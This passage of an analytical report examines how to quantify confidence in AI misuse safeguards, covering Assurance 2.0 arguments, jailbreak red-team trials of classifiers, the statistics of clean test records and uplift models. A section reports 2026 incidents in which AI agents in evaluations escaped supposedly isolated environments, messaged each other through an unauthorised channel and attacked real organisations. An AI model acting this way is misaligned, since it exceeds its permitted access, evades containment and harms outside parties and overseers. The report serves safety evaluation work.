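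If a safeguard fails completely, the risk is no higher than it would be without it, unless the safeguard makes matters worse, for example by encouraging the company to give more people access. Suppose the company in the invented example is 95% confident that its safeguards reduce expected harm from $400 million to $100 million or less. If it assumes that they otherwise do nothing, expected harm is at most 0.95 × $100 million + 0.05 × $400 million, or $115 million. That is within the $150 million limit, and the company needs only about 83% confidence to stay within it. The appraisal requires even less confidence. The safeguards cost $90 million, so they are worth buying if the company is more than 30% confident that they prevent $300 million of harm.

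Doubt raises the average failure probability even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled a system whose most likely failure probability is 0.3%, near the middle of the SIL 2 band. An expert's uncertainty is lopsided because the true value can't be below zero but could be many times higher than 0.3%, and these high values pull up the average. Once confidence that the system meets SIL 2 falls below about 67%, the average failure probability is in the SIL 1 band.

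The three researchers also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three of the experts had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their judgments implied an average failure probability of 1%, on the boundary with SIL 1. The researchers suggest claiming one level below the most likely one, and at least two below if the argument is based on having followed a good process. Two of the researchers had served on a study group that proposed a companion to ALARP, under which a company should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in its safety claims.

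### Passing confidence up an argument

A safety case usually contains many claims, and its authors need a way to combine their confidence in each one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0, a method that builds a case from small blocks. Each block has a parent claim, the subclaims that support it, and usually a "side-claim", a condition that must hold for the reasoning to be valid. For the parent claim "the system is safe", the subclaims might be that engineers have dealt with each known hazard, and the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims.

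Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Under the method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the safety case includes the defeaters and how they were addressed, and assessors use both to assess confidence. In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, a company has successfully tested its emergency shutdown procedure. Evidence that staff might not follow the procedure in a real emergency is a defeater for the claim that the test was representative.

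If the assessors refute a defeater, they can set it aside. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. The assessors can also accept it as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is negligible. Until the defeater is resolved in one of these ways, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join the search for defeaters, because people who write a safety case are trying to reach a particular conclusion. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch.

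The assessors calculate confidence only after that, starting with the evidence and working upwards. The original version of Assurance 2.0 had two methods. The product method multiplies together the confidence in each supporting claim, which is correct if the claims are independent and the parent claim needs all of them. The sum of doubts method adds up the doubt in each claim and subtracts the total from 100%. With two claims at 90% each, the product method gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. The 80% is a lower bound however the claims depend on each other, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false.

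Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The parent claim is that if someone used the AI system for a new type of cyberattack, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every such attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
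- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims has its own evidence and side-claim, and another side-claim covers the whole step, which makes seven components. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the subclaims given their evidence, and some further doubt about the side-claims. The product method gave about 20% confidence in the parent claim. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

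Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each of the seven components would need for 95% overall, if all were equal. Under the product method, p⁷ = 0.95, where p is the confidence in each component, so p is 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, the seven doubts can total at most 5%, or 0.71% each, so p is 99.29%. They expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the seven components are only a fragment of the case. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product would be about 50%, and reaching 95% overall would require about 99.95% in each.

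This result depends on the methods' assumptions. Both assume that the parent claim needs every component claim to be true, so adding a claim with any doubt lowers the calculated confidence. A thorough case can therefore score worse than a careless one that leaves its assumptions out. The product method also assumes independence, which is doubtful here because the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If a competent team tends to do all three well, the true confidence is higher than the product. The sum of doubts bound doesn't need independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption.

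### A second line of argument

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, two of the method's developers, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both produce very low figures for the top-level claim of a large case and largely ignore the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the parent claim. They still multiply the confidence figures for the seven-day claim, because staff can't revise a safety case in response to an undetected attack. Each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so on their reading the product is exact for this example.

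Two separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If they are independent, the claim lacks support only when both fail, so the assessor multiplies the doubts instead of the confidences. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

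A second line of argument would make Barrett and colleagues' target easier to reach. Two independent arguments at about 78% each would be enough for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If each argument had seven components, each component would need about 96.4% confidence instead of 99.3%, which is still demanding but allows about five times as much doubt.

The gain from a second argument depends on the two arguments failing independently. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that the informal case for a second argument resembles the case for multi-version software, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. For an AI safeguard, the two arguments might rest on a red-team test and a record of few detected attacks in service. An attack that neither the testers nor the monitors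 know how to recognise would undermine both. Bloomfield and Rushby show that two arguments at 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be as low as 49% or as high as 98% if they are not.

Their way of allowing for this problem seems too harsh, however. If the assessor is only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are sufficiently independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90%, which gives just under 90%, less than the 95% from testing alone. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, the company would still have its test results. Using 95% in that case and 99.5% otherwise gives about 99%.

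### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A confidence of 50% may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Subjective logic separates these cases by replacing the single number with three that add up to one: belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

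- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Nine successes and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 900 successes and 100 failures, belief is about 0.90 and uncertainty is only 0.002. An analyst gets a single expected probability by adding a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applied these formulas to a car's traffic-cone detector, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. Belief was 0.9558, disbelief 0.0434 and uncertainty 0.0008. This uncertainty reflects the number of cones but not whether the test images resembled real roads, so the researchers added some by hand for doubts about the data. Similarly, for a classifier tested on 100,000 old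 attacks, the formulas would give almost no uncertainty even if attackers had since changed their methods.

The example also blurs the distinction between a probability in a claim and confidence in the claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach a belief of 0.9558 to a claim about the model's performance, but this number is almost the same as the detector's success rate of 95.66%. If the test images were representative, someone could be almost certain both that the true success rate was above 94% and that it was below 98%, so 0.9558 would be a poor measure of confidence in either statement.

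Belief-function methods, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, represent ignorance by assigning belief to sets of possibilities. An assessor might assign 70% to "the safeguard works", 10% to "it doesn't work" and the remaining 20% to "either". Belief that it works is then 70%, while its plausibility, which is 100% minus the belief that it doesn't work, is 90%. The assessor can report this range instead of a single number. Researchers disagree about how to combine such judgments from several sources, especially when they conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods are plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps that build on it.

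Earlier work with subjective logic covered only parts of a safety case. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) set out rules for passing the three numbers through an entire argument. The rules use one operation when a claim needs all its subclaims, another when any one subclaim would be enough, and a third to merge several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Each inference has its own two judgments of how likely the conclusion is, one if the premise is true and one if it is false.

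Herd, Kelly and colleagues tried this on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. With complete uncertainty about all three, the top claim was completely uncertain. With full belief in all three, belief in the top claim was only 0.86 and uncertainty was 0.14, because they had given each inference an uncertainty of 0.05. With mixed evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. They chose all the inputs, so the example shows that the rules work as intended but not that the outputs are accurate. They acknowledge that some of the rules assume independent evidence, and that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset.

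### Effort and trustworthiness

These methods need many judgments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how many for three of them. One uses Bayesian networks, which model how the claims depend on each other, and another uses belief functions. The third is their own method, Certus, which lets assessors express levels of belief in words. Assuming that software supplies sensible defaults, they estimated that an argument with about 350 elements, roughly the average size of six published cases, would require 480 decisions (14 hours of work) with the Bayesian method, 735 (26 hours) with belief functions and 390 (13 hours) with Certus.

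The hours are rough because Diemert and Weber state that they based the timings on intuition. They allowed five minutes for each judgment about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but probably not to judge whether a red-team test represents future attackers. With an hour for each of the 132 pieces of evidence, the estimate for Certus would rise from 13 hours to about 134. Even that would be little time for a frontier AI company to spend if the resulting figure were reliable.

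Reliability is the more serious problem. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking the method against past cases. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to such examples, the answers often became implausible.

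One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, meaning that it almost certainly omitted a hazard, the method still gave 86.4% confidence that the system was safe.

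Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would multiply by the confidence in the list, reducing the result to about 0.009%. They add that an assessor would have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything. They give the same answer to another of Graydon and Holloway's objections, that one very weak claim can disappear in an average of 20.

This defence is weaker when a claim is doubtful but not obviously false. Bloomfield and Rushby's method averages confidence across subclaims that cover separate parts of a problem, so one subclaim at 95% and another at 50% give a simple average of 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway point out that splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because such arguments should divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would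 each deserve less confidence. But attacks on an AI system have no obvious division, so a developer could improve its score by splitting its strongest claims. The method allows each claim to be weighted by its share of the risk, which would prevent this, but the developer would then have to estimate how much of the risk each type of attack accounts for.

A more modest case for the calculations is that they can reveal weak claims even if nobody trusts the final figure. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, states that assessors use the probabilities to keep track of strong and weak parts of an argument, not to make overall decisions. Barrett and colleagues found reliable numbers hard to produce but thought that trying could improve a safety case. In their seven-day example, the weakest evidence was for detection, at 60%. Raising it to 90% would increase overall confidence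 from about 20% to 30%, while raising the figure for revising the safety case from 90% to 99% would add only about two percentage points. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and this would still be true if the 60% were really 50% or 70%.

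## Tests and operating records of AI safeguards

Evidence about AI safeguards comes mainly from tests, in which people or programs try to get past a safeguard, and from operating records, such as logs of blocked requests, reports from outside researchers and accounts of incidents.

### What a safeguard evaluation measures

As evidence of a safeguard's safety benefit, evaluators usually measure the share of harmful requests it blocks and the time an expert needs to get a harmful answer anyway. They usually also measure two drawbacks, the share of harmless requests it refuses by mistake and the extra computing it requires. False refusals also affect how to read a block rate, because a classifier that refused everything would block every harmful request.

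AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that a developer work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence from red teams, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess it.
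4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards).
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The last step, deciding whether to release a model, requires a threshold. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which measurements developers should use and what values would be good enough for a given level of risk. A result such as "seven hours of expert effort" is not enough to make that decision unless someone has worked out how many hours would deter the attackers in question.

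*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows the five steps for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely routes to a particular harm. A paid red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each tester's result is a curve of requests answered against time spent. One safeguard could yield its first answer after ten hours and all the others within the next ten minutes, while another takes ten hours for every answer. The second is much stronger, even though both took equally long to beat the first time.

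Some safeguards, such as account bans, would disrupt such a test. Banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer tell testers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their results. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, which determines the size of the penalty.

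The curves support a safety claim only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers and the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use. The testers must also have at least the attackers' skill, resources and motivation, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in deployment. These conditions are side-claims in Assurance 2.0, and each needs its own evidence.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

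Anthropic has published two large trials of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with CBRN weapons. The company trains the classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In the first trial described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten CBRN questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody got past the classifiers with answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a flaw in the software around the classifier.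 A real attacker would still have had the answers, so the case counts against the safeguard as a whole, though not against the classifier.

The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, so the researchers built a more practical system and tested it automatically. On jailbreak attempts kept out of the system's training, it cut the share that got through from 86% for the model alone to under 5%, a factor of at least 17. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this later system with its low refusal rate.

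*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems with a similar procedure. It counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if the method got more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Running cost (first system = 100) |
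|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Screen using the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in running cost is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

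Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the last system in the background on real traffic for a month. The rate includes correct refusals, but most refusals were probably mistakes. At that rate, the system flags about 500 requests in every million. If one request in a million were dangerous, at most one of those 500 flags would be correct.

AISI measures how long experts take to break a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but this took 10 minutes for one and over 7 hours for the other, roughly a fortyfold difference. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

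The 10-minute result involved a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour result required a new method, so part of the fortyfold difference reflects what other people had published. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, but a novice could avoid that work by copying someone else's. If the 7-hour method became public and the company did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

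Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and protection was often much weaker outside biology. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another company's model, or about the same model in a different field.

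### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard goes through n tests without a failure. If it misses a proportion p of harmful requests and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a miss, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its safeguard misses at most 1% of requests. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time.

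Supporting a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so 0.1% needs 3,000 trials without a failure and 0.01% needs 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the company would then need about 474 trials to support the 1% claim. This approach is impractical for rare disasters. To support RobotCorp's claim that the chance of unacceptable harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000, a clean record would have to cover 30,000 independent three-month periods, or 7,500 years of operation.

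The formula also assumes that future requests come from the same pool as the tests. Similarly, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that capability results on one set of tasks support statistical predictions about other tasks from that set, but that it is unclear how far they apply elsewhere. A success proves that a system has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the tester did not bring it out. Likewise, one jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but however many attempts are unsuccessful, someone else might still succeed.

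An attacker's attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. Suppose a safeguard has a weakness that takes about 30 hours to find. A company could hire 300 testers for an hour each, record no misses, and claim a miss rate of at most 1%. But anyone who spent a week on it would get through. There is no single miss rate for the formula to estimate, because the rate is near zero before an attacker finds the weakness and near 100% afterwards.

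The 1% upper bound also assumes that the 300 requests are independent. If they are rewordings of ten basic attacks, they may provide little more information than ten trials, and the upper bound for ten trials without a failure is 26%.

In 569,000 queries to the third system in Cunningham and colleagues' table, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. Treating the queries as independent trials would give an upper bound of about 1 in 190,000 on the chance that a query yields such a jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation also makes hours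 of human effort a less stable measure of a safeguard's strength.

It is safer to describe a clean record by the effort behind it, including how long each person tried, because many short attempts can miss a weakness that one long attempt would find. The 4,720 hours in Sharma and colleagues' trial average about 12 hours per person invited, though they were probably spread very unevenly. When Cunningham and colleagues later tested a system of the same basic design, participants found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

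### Whether there is a benefit to measure

A safeguard on an AI assistant can prevent only the harm the assistant would add without it. Block rates and expert hours do not measure that harm. AISI cautions that how readily a model answers harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how access to language models affects people's laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group a sample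 came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates a comparison of unmitigated risk with baseline risk.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

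The models may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a one-sided 5% test, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold increase from 6.6% would require about 1,200 people in each group, more than 15 times as many as they had.

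If the trial cannot distinguish unmitigated risk from baseline risk, it cannot show that a safeguard has any benefit. Even a perfect safeguard leaves the baseline risk in place, so the largest possible benefit is the difference between unmitigated and baseline risk. Testing a safeguard directly would require a third group using the protected models, and the effect would probably be smaller than the effect this trial was too small to detect.

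The invented example assumed that the unprotected assistant makes attempts ten times as likely to succeed. With Hong and colleagues' estimates instead, unmitigated risk and the most that any safeguard could prevent would be:

| Effect of the assistant on success | Unmitigated risk a year | Largest possible safety benefit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | $30 million | None |
| 1.42 times | $57 million | $17 million |
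| 2.62 times | $105 million | $65 million |

Safeguards costing $90 million would fail the appraisal at every point in this range, and the assistant would meet a limit of $150 million without them. But if their cost fell by the same proportion as that of Anthropic's classifiers, to about $3 million, they would be worth buying if the assistant raised success rates by at least 8% and the safeguards removed the whole increase. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because success on a laboratory task is not the same as success in an attack.

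The models also date from mid-2025, when the best available included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out partway through the study, and companies have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect. The result is therefore not good evidence that safeguards on current models prevent little harm.

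Written tests gave a different result. AISI found that novices using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Both results could be right, because writing a plan does not require steady hands or sterile technique. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Safeguard evaluations usually score written answers, so they may overstate the harm that blocking an answer prevents. Researchers still need a way to convert test results into expected harm.

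### Bug bounties and misuse monitoring

Operating records cover attacks by real adversaries, which testers can only imitate. But the records leave out any attacks that the company's monitoring missed. Unlike a tester, the company therefore doesn't know how many attempts there were.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, possibly through a bug bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk was on course to exceed the limit, their hypothetical developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The developer would also buy jailbreaks on the black market if the price fell below what a novice attacker might pay. They define a novice as having less than $30,000 available, so a reliable jailbreak on sale for $500 would be a warning even if the developer had detected no attacks.

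An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. If nobody collects a $15,000 reward, finding a universal jailbreak may take more than $15,000 worth of effort. Few skilled people may have tried, or someone may have found one and not disclosed it. The company should therefore report how many people took part and for how long, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Detection is itself a safeguard that can fail, and monitoring records omit the attempts it misses. Suppose a company faces 1,000 misuse attempts in one year and detects 90% of them. The next year it faces another 1,000, but attackers have become better at hiding and it detects only half. Recorded attempts fall from 900 to 500, which looks like progress, but undetected attempts rise from 100 to 500.

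A company could check for this by having a red team send harmful requests through the live system without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff caught 45 out of 50, the company would have a rough detection rate of 90% for attacks of that kind. The test is similar to testing a shut-off valve once a year. Like other red-team tests, it is limited because real attackers may use methods the red team does not know.

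Operating records can prove that a failure is possible. One confirmed case of serious misuse would disprove a claim that the safeguards always work, and an account of what happened could reveal a problem that no test covered.

### What the 2026 incidents say about containment

Containment means keeping an AI system in an environment where it cannot affect the outside world. Evaluators depend on it when they test dangerous abilities with other safeguards switched off. In July 2026, two AI companies learned that environments they had treated as isolated were not.

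Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In an independent investigation also published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

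On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents dated back to April.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the incident did not involve a failed internet barrier. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the technical report on his blog, gives the incident's dates as 25 to 28 July. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AISI findings quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The attempts failed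 and AISI knows of no resulting harm, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents refute any safety case that treated isolation as certain. In Assurance 2.0 terms, they are confirmed defeaters for the claim that an environment is isolated because its designers intended it to be. Calculating a failure rate for containment would also require the number of evaluations that stayed contained.

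Engineers who use layers of protection analysis would ask whether anyone had tested the barrier as installed. A misconfigured test environment, like a failed valve, can go unnoticed, and Anthropic's environment had problems for months before the company disclosed them. Evaluators could try to reach the outside world from inside the environment before each series of tests and after any change. Without such checks, containment would fail the auditability condition and receive no credit in the analysis.

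Containment and monitoring may also fail together, because monitoring staff may not recognise the actions that get past containment. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents as the probable source of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that monitoring added little protection of its own in that case. The 1,200 agents were not 1,200 independent trials of containment, because they shared an environment and communicated with each other.

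The strength of a barrier also depends on what it has to contain. A more capable AI agent may find routes out that earlier ones missed, and agents can differ in how often they try. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could easily have seen no attacks in 30 runs of Sol and inferred an upper bound of 10%, about a third of the rate reported for Astra. Evidence about containment therefore applies only to the models tested, and evaluators need to gather it again when they move to a more capable one.

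## Models that turn test results into expected harm avoided

A red team may find that getting past a safeguard takes an extra month. To estimate how much harm that month prevents, a company also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would keep trying and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model" of novices who use an AI assistant to attempt one kind of large-scale attack. Its output is the risk the assistant adds, but the same inputs also give the safeguard's safety benefit.

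### Turning a risk level into a threshold

The company first needs a limit in the same units as the model's output, such as deaths or dollars a year. AI companies usually describe risk levels in words, so the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper converts a level into an expected amount of harm. The developer then tries to show that the protected assistant is about as risky as an unprotected one from a lower tier.

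Suppose the company in the invented example already offers a weaker assistant without special safeguards, and experts estimate that attempts using it succeed 0.75% of the time. With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected harm is $150 million a year, which becomes the limit for the stronger assistant. This procedure doesn't show that $150 million a year is an acceptable amount of harm. If nobody ever justified releasing the weaker assistant, the new limit is unjustified too.

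Other industries have used numerical limits on risk for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation rules, under which the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies then had no comparable limits, only capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They advised basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They also warned that a risk threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

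### From evasion time to a success curve

Clymer and colleagues count as an attempt any case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat estimate four inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts a year
- D, the expected damage from each success
- f(t), the probability density of t, the time a person puts into an attempt
- pₙₒₙₑ(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds if the company does not release the assistant

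They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate two more:

- pₚᵣₑ(t), the same chance with the unprotected assistant
- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes to the unprotected assistant per unit of time

The safeguard tests supply E(r), the total time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. The company can then calculate pₚₒₛₜ(t), the chance of success with the protected assistant:

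pₚₒₛₜ(r/Q + E(r)) = pₚᵣₑ(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a person needs time r/Q to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) to that time without making the requests more useful, so they shift the success curve to the right. E(r) is a random variable because some people find ways around safeguards faster than others.

The invented example has so far used only average success probabilities, which come from the following assumptions. Half of the 20 people give up after 12 weeks and half after 36. With the unprotected assistant, their chance of success rises by one percentage point for every 12 weeks they spend. They make 10 harmful requests per week of work, and evading the safeguards takes three extra weeks for every 10 requests. Someone who gives up after 12 weeks therefore spends three weeks on work and nine on evasion, and gets only 30 answers. That person's chance of success is 0.25%, the same as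 after three weeks with the unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Success after 12 weeks | Success after 36 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.25% | 0.75% | 0.5% |

E(r) must also include the time penalties for account bans, which come from the separate ban test. Experts adjust that test's result for illegal methods the testers cannot use, such as buying stolen documents. If a new account takes five days to get and a tester would have been banned three times, the company adds 15 days to that tester's total. The company needs to repeat the ban test only when it changes its identity checks.

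The test also has to account for patching, because the hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every test request answered before the next update, but experts judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests.

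### Added risk and safety benefit

The expected annual harm in each situation is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success:

- Baseline risk: Rₙₒₙₑ = aD ∫ pₙₒₙₑ(t) f(t) dt
- Unmitigated risk: Rₚᵣₑ = aD ∫ pₚᵣₑ(t) f(t) dt
- Residual risk: Rₚₒₛₜ = aD ∫ pₚₒₛₜ(t) f(t) dt

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and weights the chance of success for each attempt length by how common that length is. Clymer and colleagues calculate added risk, Rₚₒₛₜ − Rₙₒₙₑ, whereas the safety benefit is Rₚᵣₑ − Rₚₒₛₜ.

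The published equation for Rₙₒₙₑ contains pₚᵣₑ(t) instead of pₙₒₙₑ(t). This must be a mistake, because the paper defines Rₙₒₙₑ as the risk with no assistant. Anyone who used the equation as printed would subtract unmitigated risk instead of baseline risk. In the invented example, added risk would then be −$300 million, the negative of the safety benefit.

With the correct curve, aD is $20 billion and the three risks are $40 million, $400 million and $100 million, as before. The least certain of the success probabilities may be the one with safeguards, since it depends on how well the red team imitated real attackers. If it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%, the results are:

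| Success with safeguards | Residual risk | Added risk | Safety benefit | Benefit minus $90 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $60 million | $20 million | $340 million | $250 million |
| 0.5% | $100 million | $60 million | $300 million | $210 million |
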